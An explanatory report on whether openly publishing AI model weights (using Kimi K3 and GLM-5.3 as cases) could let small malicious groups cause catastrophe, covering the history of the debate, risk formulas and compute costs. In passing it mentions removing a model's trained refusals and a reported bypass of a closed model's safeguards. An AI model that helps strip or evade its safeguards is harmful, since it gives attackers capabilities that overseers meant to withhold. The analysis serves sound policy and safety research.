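# Open Publication of Powerful AI and the Risk of Catastrophe Caused by a Small Group

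## What is published when an AI system is released openly, and what is feared?

Open publication of an AI system means putting the trained system on the internet for anyone to download. The system is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text, computer code or instructions for other software. Other developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access to them. Some researchers and officials worry that open publication could one day give a few malicious people the means to cause a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends partly on what is released, because a developer can publish much or little of what it has.

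### The parts of an AI system

A developer begins with training code, which feeds examples to a network of adjustable numbers and, after each batch, shifts the numbers slightly to bring the network's output closer to what the developer wants. The examples are called the training data. For a language model, they are an enormous body of text, followed by narrower sets such as worked tasks and problems with checkable answers. The final values of the numbers when training ends are the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts from many countries, defines weights as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the weights and big enough computers can run the model using freely available software, without the training code or data, so arguments about publication are mostly about the weights.

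An open release can also include a written account of the method, usually a technical report, which helps others build their own models. It can also include an agent framework, which is software that lets a model use tools to do things like run commands, open web pages and edit files. The framework passes the results back to the model, so it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one.

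Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how a developer may publish some of these parts and hold back others. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The programmer Simon Willison, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Moonshot AI released the weights with a technical report and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), parts of its infrastructure, including code for the model's heaviest calculations and tools for running agents at scale. An independent inventory, Diogenes / Oratis's *Kimi K3*, lists six code repositories under permissive licences and a 47-page report.

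Moonshot AI also recommends its own agent framework, Kimi Code CLI, but K3 does not depend on it. In Moonshot's tests on its in-house coding benchmark, K3 scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Claude Code, the framework of the American developer Anthropic. Frameworks are therefore close to interchangeable, and a developer that published weights without one would withhold very little.

Moonshot did not release K3's training data. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on its own platform, lists the size, collection and labelling of the data as undisclosed, based on the model card. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says that the longer technical report describes how Moonshot gathered the data, but the datasets themselves are missing, and nobody could rebuild K3 from scratch with what Moonshot has published. This is a serious gap for a scientist who wants to know why the model behaves as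 it does, but a much smaller one for somebody who only wants to use or alter the model, because further training can start from the finished weights. GLM-5.3, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released a month later, shows how much such training can achieve. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over the previous version to work done on the same base model. Z.ai is a well-equipped laboratory, though, and most people who download weights could not match its effort.

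### Open-weight, open source and closed

These gaps explain a disagreement over terms. Software engineers generally reserve "open source" for programs whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse for any purpose. K3 doesn't meet that standard, partly because its training data are missing and partly because its licence restricts some businesses. As Willison pointed out, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have taken more than 20 million dollars in revenue over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source". Journalists use the terms more loosely, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both. Other releases come closer to the engineers' standard. Z.ai released the weights of a smaller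 model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

An open-weight model, as the term is used here, is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run, whether or not its code and data are also public. Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model's licence makes little difference to the risk of catastrophe, because its terms restrain companies but are unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

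### A service and a file

When someone uses a closed model, each request goes to computers that the developer runs or rents, where the developer can inspect it, refuse it or trace it to an account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Most of the account holders were presumably not planning mass murder, since the company bans accounts for breaking any of its terms, including the rules on which countries it serves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more informative. It describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from espionage and fraud to biological misuse. In each, the company disrupted the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where it thought this appropriate, passed intelligence to the authorities. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological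 weapons* reports that five of the cases concerned researchers whose biological work could have aided weapons development, and that Anthropic closed their accounts.

A closed developer can also withdraw a model entirely. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that officials had acted after learning of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the technique was narrow and the order a misunderstanding, but it saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone, which it did that evening. The shutdown removed a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

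Still, a closed service cannot prevent all misuse. One criminal group stole a customer's access key and, by Anthropic's account, used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian espionage operation had targeted more than twenty organisations by the time the company finished investigating it. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it noticed. A closed developer can intervene, which is valuable, but it may do so late or miss a case altogether.

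With a published file the developer loses that power. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute lists what closed developers can do (detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, control who has access, withdraw the model) and concludes that on release "these options are lost permanently". The mechanics are simple enough:

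- Monitoring fails because the model runs on the user's own machine and no request reaches the developer.
- Banning fails because there is no account to close.
- The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old file works as well as it did before.
- Deleting the original leaves every copy where it is.

The refusals that a developer has trained into the model do travel with the weights, though users can often remove them easily.

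K3 is so large that Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors on which AI models run. Many users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, a middle position between the service and the private copy. The hosting company can monitor its customers and ban them, much as Anthropic does, but only if it chooses to. When the weights came out on 27 July, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. If one provider turns a user away, the user can try another, and anyone with the hardware can run K3 without a provider.

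K3 had been available for some days by then, but only as a service, and during that time Moonshot had the same controls as any closed developer. Z.ai went through the same change more deliberately. On 14 August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls and let selected security partners use the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also conceded it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public. It released them in late August. The model's page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a single month, and other users have posted 37 compressed versions and three that they had trained further. Automated systems probably account for many of the downloads, but nobody could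 now recall all the copies.

On the same page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A closed developer surprised like this after launch can tighten its filters the next day, but an open-weight developer has to learn everything important before release, including what the model might do after others retrain it.

Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a fact about open weights, and Z.ai has in effect conceded it. People disagree about what should follow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities testing for worst-case misuse before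 release, including by deliberately retraining models to cause harm. It also includes tools for tracing harmful models after release, on the grounds that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public.

Permanence also has benefits. No supplier can change or switch off an open-weight model that a hospital or ministry runs itself, and after the events of 12 June, losing access to a model is a realistic concern. AISI adds that users can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their own tasks and pay only for computing, and that some safety research is possible only with access to weights. Defenders benefit too. According to Axios, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while investigating a break-in because the safeguards on leading American models got in the way. In July 2026 more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though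 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

### What people fear

Building a leading model takes a great deal of money, expert staff, large amounts of data and many processors, and very few organisations can bring all of these together. The fear is that a handful of people with murderous aims, who could never build such a model, could download a published one. They could then remove its refusals, connect it to an agent framework and use it to plan and carry out an attack that would otherwise have been beyond them. They might make and spread a dangerous pathogen, or break into and disable systems that keep people alive, such as power grids, hospitals or water supplies. No developer would see their requests, and nobody could take the model back once its role became clear. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*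 (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, examines the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors and the failure of policy to keep up.

In this debate, "catastrophe" can refer to events that differ in scale by several orders of magnitude. A mass-casualty attack kills a large number of people in one place or one campaign. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000. A global catastrophe, as defined here, kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people today. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 fell well short of that, killing about 50 million people by the usual estimate, roughly 3 per cent of the world's population at the time. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

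Evidence about one of these scales does not settle the others. A trial showing that a published model helps novices to produce a poison would be direct evidence about mass-casualty attacks, but little evidence about a global catastrophe. A poison harms only those it reaches. Killing a tenth of humanity, across every continent, would require something that spreads by itself, which is a different technical problem. Extinction is harder again, since the attack would also have to reach isolated populations and defeat every attempt to recover. Conversely, a convincing argument that no small group could end civilisation would not rule out that one could kill a million people.

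Cyber results need particular care. In one test, AISI had models attack a simulated company network of about twenty machines, without active defenders, and counted how many of the attack's 32 steps each could complete. A high count is evidence about break-ins. Inferring deaths on any of the three scales requires further assumptions about which systems an attacker could reach, how long those systems would stay down, and who would die in the meantime. AISI also warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

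## Why might publication put catastrophe within reach of a small group?

The argument is mainly about numbers. Almost nobody wants to kill people by the million, but if millions of people hold the means to do it, there may be somebody among them who does. It has five premises:

1. Some AI system, now or in future, can give its users enough capability to cause a catastrophe.
2. Publishing that system gives the capability to everyone.
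3. A few of those people want to use it for mass killing.
4. Defenders will not stop all of them.
5. Nobody can reverse the publication.

If all five hold, a small group will sooner or later succeed. Each of them is more demanding than it looks.

Publication can put catastrophe within a small group's reach only if software can supply the capability the group lacks. A good enough model may make up for missing knowledge, planning or skilled computer work, but it may not make up for a missing laboratory, rare material or hands-on skill. How much capability is enough also depends on the scale of the catastrophe.

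Running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes dozens of accelerators or a willing hosting company, so publication does not literally put it within everyone's reach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts the people who could make real use of a leading open-weight model into three tiers: skilled developers with modest hardware and public tools, professional teams able to retrain the model fully and build agents around it, and actors with resources close to the original developer's. A release reaches all three at once, and the developer cannot exclude any of them. The framework concludes that capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer judges that a model could enable a stated harm, may need to be lower for open-weight models. The argument for catastrophic risk requires only that a release reach somebody dangerous who lacked the capability before.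 It also takes only one developer to publish, even if all the others hold back (philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse).

For a catastrophe to happen, the same person or group must both want to kill on this scale and be able to. Defenders must also fail to stop at least one attempt, and then fail to keep the damage below the level of catastrophe with vaccines, quarantine or repairs.

Few people dispute the fifth premise, but a file can stop being dangerous even if it lasts for ever. An old model may no longer be enough for an attack once there are better vaccines or more secure software, so the risk depends on how long defenders take to put these in place.

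### OpenAI's founding and the first objections

People in AI began arguing about this in public in December 2015, when OpenAI launched as an American non-profit laboratory. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2015) called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and strongly encouraged researchers to publish their papers and code. In an interview at the time, the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to contain the occasional malicious user in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything that could oppose it.

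Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. It opens with a parable set in the 1920s, in which some members of the elite fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they find a design anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. A badly built device destroys one hemisphere, and within a week the other is destroyed too.

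The parable is about accidents, and so is most of the essay. Alexander thought that worrying about Dr. Evil was premature, since nobody yet knew how to make a very powerful AI obey anyone. He was more afraid of "Dr. Amoral", who is merely careless. He argued that if a careful team publishes its discoveries while it is still testing them, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used. Alexander granted that openness would be sensible if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. He took malice seriously only in the case where AI quickly becomes strong enough to defeat an army and still obeys its user.

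The present argument about small groups therefore grew out of what Alexander treated as a side issue. It also assumes less than his argument, which depended on AI suddenly becoming much more capable and escaping human control. A murderous group with an obedient model would be dangerous even if the model had improved gradually.

*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, argues that a sudden leap is unlikely and that early human-level systems would use so many resources and interact so much with the world that governments could detect a secret project and stop it. This is a fair answer to the fear of a secret superintelligence. It is weaker when a few people run a published model on rented machines, because their computing use would look much like that of thousands of legitimate customers.

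OpenAI's founders also had doubts. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed three weeks before the launch that the bylaws require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Alexander's essay to Musk and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that it would make sense to "start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange during its legal dispute with Musk to show that its mission had never implied releasing the most advanced systems.

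### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, knew of no academic work on the question when he took it up. His analysis appeared as a technical report in 2016 and in a journal in 2017. The journal version, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, draws different conclusions about the near future and the time when AI matches or exceeds human ability.

In the short term, openness looks beneficial because existing techniques spread faster and more people can use them at little cost. The medium-term economic effects are less clear, because firms that cannot profit from their discoveries may invest less in research. Bostrom's best guess was that a laboratory becoming more open would speed up progress somewhat, and that faster progress would be beneficial on balance. He acknowledged that AI could have military uses, enable cyber attacks and give terrorists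 new tools, but he thought favourable effects in the same areas were at least as plausible.

His long-term worry is that developers will race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose a very advanced system, once otherwise finished, needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and still be ahead. If its rivals are only a few weeks behind, it may lose the lead to somebody less careful. A safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times slower could also lose a developer its lead. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

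No one in this story means any harm, so it describes a different route to disaster from an attack by a malicious group. The passage closest to the small-group argument is where Bostrom considers whether the world will end up with one coordinated decision-making authority, which he calls a singleton, or with many independent powers. He imagines that biotechnology makes a destructive microorganism cheap to engineer while protection remains prohibitively expensive. With many independent actors, somebody would probably release it eventually, whether by accident, for blackmail, in war or from apocalyptic conviction, and the risk rises with the number of actors who have the technology.

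The best answer to Altman's argument that the good majority will restrain Dr. Evil is that a majority helps when defenders can match an attack with roughly equal effort, but much less when one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe and prevention takes far more effort than attack. Bostrom also doubted that a large number of AIs would keep each other in check. Open development encourages everyone to build on the same designs, so the systems might share the same flaws.

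His assessment depends heavily on what a developer shares:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Probably good in the near term. Risky near the end of a race, because it removes the leader's room to pause |
| Data | Similar to science and code, with privacy to protect as well. Many data sets matter only to one application |
| Safety techniques | Good, as long as little else leaks out with them |
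| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed. Society can prepare better, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, since it builds trust between competitors |

Trained weights are missing from the list. In 2016 it was natural to think of code as the dangerous part. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. She wrote that releasing all the code needed to run a human-level system, especially before thorough testing, would be "extremely unsafe", since anyone with enough computing power could run it. Her description of that danger now fits weights better than code. Publishing weights equalises more than Bostrom allowed for, because the recipient gets the product of the developer's computing power and data without having to match either, and pays only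 to run the model.

A critic can object that restricting publication may do more harm than openness, because it would leave powerful AI in fewer hands. OpenAI's founders had feared that outcome. Bostrom saw it as an advantage of openness that a small group would be less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, and he expected outside researchers to be useful critics of a project's safety. He still judged the political effects of a tighter race to be negative on balance for existential risk, and he called all his conclusions tentative.

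### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom returned to the idea of many actors in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), this time for technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and he points out that a technology cannot be un-invented.

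Bostrom's main example is an alternative history called "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, so only nine states have them. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The method could not be kept secret, because other scientists would rediscover it, and the materials would be too common to confiscate. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities, and that even the optimistic outcome would involve abandoned cities, harsh punishments and constant surveillance.

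The hypothesis is that technology will at some point reach a level where the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, governments cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crime, no reliable mechanism solves global problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output for over a decade. This report uses a slightly lower threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity.

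The hypothesis can apply even if a weapon is not both very easy to make and very destructive. If an ordinary person could build a bomb that destroys a city, no single attacker could devastate civilisation, but hundreds might each destroy a city. In a case at the other extreme, which Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of five semi-skilled people works for a year and produces a biological agent that kills billions after one release. One such team is enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. If the team's year of work yielded only one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. The small-group argument about AI is closer to the biological case, because it depends on one success.

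One of Bostrom's suggestions for biology resembles the choice between open and closed models. He writes that society could let a few closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service, rather than let anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. His general solution goes much further, to worldwide real-time surveillance and far stronger global government. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson objects to this general solution. He doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable to cases like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. An authority strong enough to watch everyone could itself do great harm.

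Bostrom does not claim to know whether a black ball exists, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the world is safe. The physicist Michael Nielsen offers a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. For Nielsen, the disagreement depends on whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning recipes that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern (*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2023).

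Humanity's survival so far does not prove that an easy catastrophe is impossible. Nielsen points out that natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, at random, whereas somebody who understands the subject can search deliberately. AI that is good at science would presumably speed up that search, for defenders as well as attackers. Whether a recipe for catastrophe works depends on circumstances as well as the laws of physics. For example, a pathogen's danger depends on the population's immunity, and better defences could make a recipe useless.

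Bostrom and Nielsen both leave open whether any capability would let a small group cause a catastrophe. The vulnerable world hypothesis could be true because of a technology a century away, even if no AI model released this decade gives a small group that capability.

### Who would want mass destruction?

Bostrom's case for the apocalyptic residual rests mostly on the variety of human character. He reasons that, given enough people, some will do almost anything out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion. He also cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Émile Torres, a scholar of existential risk, looked more closely at the people involved and found fewer candidates than one might expect.

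Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that the goals of most terrorists, and of most states, require humanity to survive. Nationalists want a territory and revolutionaries want a different society, and they can have neither if everyone is dead. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) treats the question more fully, asking who would press a "doomsday button" if every citizen had one. To want extinction, a person must be willing to die and must want everyone else to die too. Some groups have sought mass killing and others have committed mass suicide, but Torres found no notable group that combined the two.

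Torres sees more danger in three other kinds of people. Some radical environmentalists might think the planet better off without humans or without industry. Some apocalyptic believers think that the world must end before it can be saved. The third kind, probably the most numerous, consists of individuals with private grievances, such as school shooters, who might extend their hatred to everyone if they had the means. (Torres also lists rogue states and superintelligent machines, neither of which is a small group of people.)

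In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and sickening up to 5,000. They hoped to set off a world war but believed that their followers would survive it. A group that expects to live through the end of the world has a reason to avoid a weapon it cannot control, such as a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, though it may be wrong about what it can control.

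This work is almost entirely qualitative, and its boldest claims are guesses. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have pressed a doomsday button, which is plausible but impossible to check. Shooting schoolmates is poor evidence that someone would spend a year trying to kill strangers on every continent. But the absence of a suicidal and omnicidal group in the past also proves little, since its members would have had no realistic plan to pursue and such people might show themselves only once a means existed.

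The share of people willing to cause a catastrophe also depends on its scale. A later typology, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts dangerous people by aim: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a worldwide war, or causing extinction. Very few people seem to want extinction. More might accept hundreds of millions of deaths as a step towards another goal, and still more would carry out an attack that killed thousands. Any estimate of the share of willing people is therefore meaningless unless the harm is specified.

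### The arithmetic of many actors

Even a very small share can matter if the number of people with access is large. Torres illustrates this with accidents rather than malice. If 500 people out of 10 billion each had a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that at least one would press it within a decade would be about 99 per cent.

The same reasoning gives a formula for publication. Let N be the number of people with access to a model, w the share of them who are willing to attempt a catastrophe, and s the chance that a willing person succeeds in a given year. A person picked at random from the N then has a chance of w × s of causing a catastrophe that year, and so a chance of 1 − ws of not doing so. If people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − ws) multiplied by itself N times, which for very small ws is close to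 exp(−Nws). Hence

P(at least one success in a year) ≈ 1 − exp(−Nws).

To see how it behaves, take some invented numbers. Ten million people have access (N) and one in a million is willing (w), which makes ten willing people on average. Only s changes:

| s (invented) | Nws | P in one year | P within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |

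If ten people each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, a catastrophe within a decade would be more likely than not. When the probability of catastrophe is small, it is nearly proportional to both the number of willing people and each person's chance of success, so multiplying either by ten has about the same effect.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a version with two factors: the number of actors who have the means to end civilisation, E, and the yearly chance that each of them uses it, P. The median time before somebody does so is roughly 0.7 divided by E × P years. To estimate E, Sotos, a physician, searched a medical database for scientists who had worked with genetic techniques, and found about 180,000 who were named on five or more publications over eight years. If all of them could end civilisation, and each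 had a one in 26 million chance of doing so in a given year, the median would be a century. As far as anyone knows, they cannot do so today. Sotos was counting people who might be able to exploit a technique that nobody has yet described, so his estimate assumes that such a technique exists.

He also reports a 2013 model by Cooper in which a population of 10 billion grows by 2 per cent a year and each person has a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity. Extinction takes 8,000 years on average, but the global catastrophe would come almost at once, because the initial population would contain about a thousand attackers in the first year. Extinction presumably takes so long because a small surviving population contains few attackers.

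Such formulas make the assumptions visible, but the results depend on the inputs, and w is the least certain of these. If s is 0.01 and N is 10 million, a w of one in 100 million gives a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and a w of one in 100,000 gives 63 per cent. The literature on dangerous people gives no basis for choosing between these figures. The lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is weak evidence of safety, though *Beyond the Binary* warns that it is no evidence at all. If the yearly risk were 9.5 per cent, three years in a row without a catastrophe would have a probability of 74 per cent and so would be unsurprising. If the yearly risk were 63 per cent, the probability would be only 5 per cent, and three such years would be a good reason to reject the assumptions. This reasoning applies only to years in which a sufficiently capable model was already public.

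The value of w may also rise, because an easier method may attract people who would never have tried a hard one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyber attack, each splitting the risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time raised the total risk, and no single factor explained the increase. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but its results give some reason to expect AI to change several terms at once.

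The formula also gives a total, whereas the effect of publication is the difference it makes to that total. Closed services have enormous numbers of users too, so publication may not change N the most. It may change s more, because no developer can watch for an attack and interrupt it once the model is published. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, and subtracts the harm expected without AI. It then applies a multiplier for how the developer releases the model, set at 1 for a public service and possibly higher for open weights. The paper acknowledges that using one multiplier for every kind of attack is a simplification, since a model without refusals might matter a great deal for some attacks and hardly at all for others.

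A more serious problem is that the formula treats attempts as independent, but attackers who download the same model and try the same method will tend to meet the same obstacles. Suppose s is 0.01 because there is a 1 per cent chance that the method works for everyone and a 99 per cent chance that it works for no one. With ten willing people, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 per cent in the first year and still about 1 per cent after ten years, whereas the formula gives 9.5 per cent and 63 per cent. A shared obstacle can therefore make the risk far smaller than the formula suggests, until somebody finds a way round it and tells the others. Attempts may also encourage one another. Bostrom expects that after one easy nuclear attack the idea would be on everybody's mind. However, governments would also be on their guard.

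Access does not imply competence either. Multiplying an average w by an average s is correct only if willing people are about as capable as everyone else with access. They may be less capable, if the traits that lead someone to want mass death also make it hard to finish a long technical project or keep a team together. They may also be more capable, since a determined person may study for years for this purpose. Sotos counts only people who have the "full stack", meaning they can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. By that standard he puts the number of people able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the designs are comparatively well known. Ten million downloads of a powerful model might likewise add nobody to the count, or a great many people, depending on how much of the work the model can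 do.

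## Which of the needed components does a release supply?

To use AI in an attack, a group needs a working model and the means to run it. To harm people with it, the group also needs things like materials, equipment and a way to reach its victims, and most of these have little to do with software. The table lists the components and what each kind of release contributes. "Not needed" means the developer has already done that part of the work.

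| Component | Published paper | Published training code | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes, if detailed | Yes, in working form | Not needed |
| Training code | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Training data | No | No | Not needed |
| Computing power for training | No | No | Not needed |
| Weights | No | No | Yes |
| Computing power to run the model | No | No | No |
| Skill to set up and operate the model | No | A little | No, but hosting companies sell it |
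| Agent framework | No | No | No, but good ones are free |
| Materials and equipment | No | No | No |
| Practical skill | No | No | No |
| Access to targets | No | No | No |
| Secrecy | No | No | Partly |

A detailed paper is more useful than its column suggests. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes each stage in which its developers trained a family of six language models. When they trained the smallest model on mathematics alone late in the process, its answers lost their variety, so they alternated mathematics with programming. A reader of the report can avoid the expense of repeating that mistake, but must still pay for everything else needed to train a model.

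### Code and weights

Somebody who has the weights only has to run the model, while somebody who has only the code must find the data, rent the computers and train the model, with no guarantee that it will work. The size of this difference depends on the cost of training, which developers seldom disclose.

It can be estimated. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A common approximation for the arithmetic in training is

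operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, calculates the cost of a computation by dividing its number of operations by the number an accelerator performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. The figures below assume an NVIDIA H100 accelerator running at 40 per cent of its peak speed and rented for $2.74 an hour. That was the price in actual transactions in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

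| Model | Operations | H100-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | 10²⁰ | 70 | $200 |
| Smallest *K2-Horizon* model, main training stage | 2.7 × 10²² | 19,000 | $51,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million | $5.7 million |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as many tokens as K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 million | $19 million |
| Kimi K3, if tokens grew in line with active parameters | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 22 million | $60 million |

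The K2 estimate uses the 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens given in Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but its token count is a guess, so its cost is uncertain by at least a factor of three. The higher figure is more plausible because the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown about threefold every year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

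Each of these figures covers only one successful run. The press reported that K2 Thinking, a later version of K2, cost 4.6 million dollars to train. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that this was not an official number and that the true cost was hard to quantify because much of it went on research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). A group with only the code would have to repeat some of those experiments and would need people able to do so.

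### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Once a group has the weights, the main constraint is memory. K3's 1.56-terabyte file has to fit into the combined memory of the accelerators, with room for the text the model is working on. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running language models, says the easiest way to run K3 is on eight NVIDIA B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, which makes sense for a company with many customers, but a small group doesn't need that many. The hosting company Runpod considers one machine with eight B300s suitable for trying the model out and for use by a few people at a time.

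EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of a B300 at 10.85 dollars an hour on 28 November, or 87 dollars for eight. Nebius, a large hosting company, has charged 9.50 dollars an hour for each B300 since October, or 76 dollars for eight, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Running K3 continuously for a month would therefore cost between 55,000 and 62,000 dollars. The lower estimate of K3's training cost would pay this rent for more than twenty years.

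Moonshot AI's K3 also runs on older hardware. On 28 July 2026, the day after the weights came out, the hosting company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Setting this up takes skill, and vLLM rates the job as "hard" in its recipe for K3. But the recipe is public and several companies have published step-by-step guides, so an experienced system administrator could probably manage it.

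A group willing to let someone else run the model can pay by the token, which is far cheaper for small jobs. In AISI's tests on its simulated company network, an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Harder work costs more, as when Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

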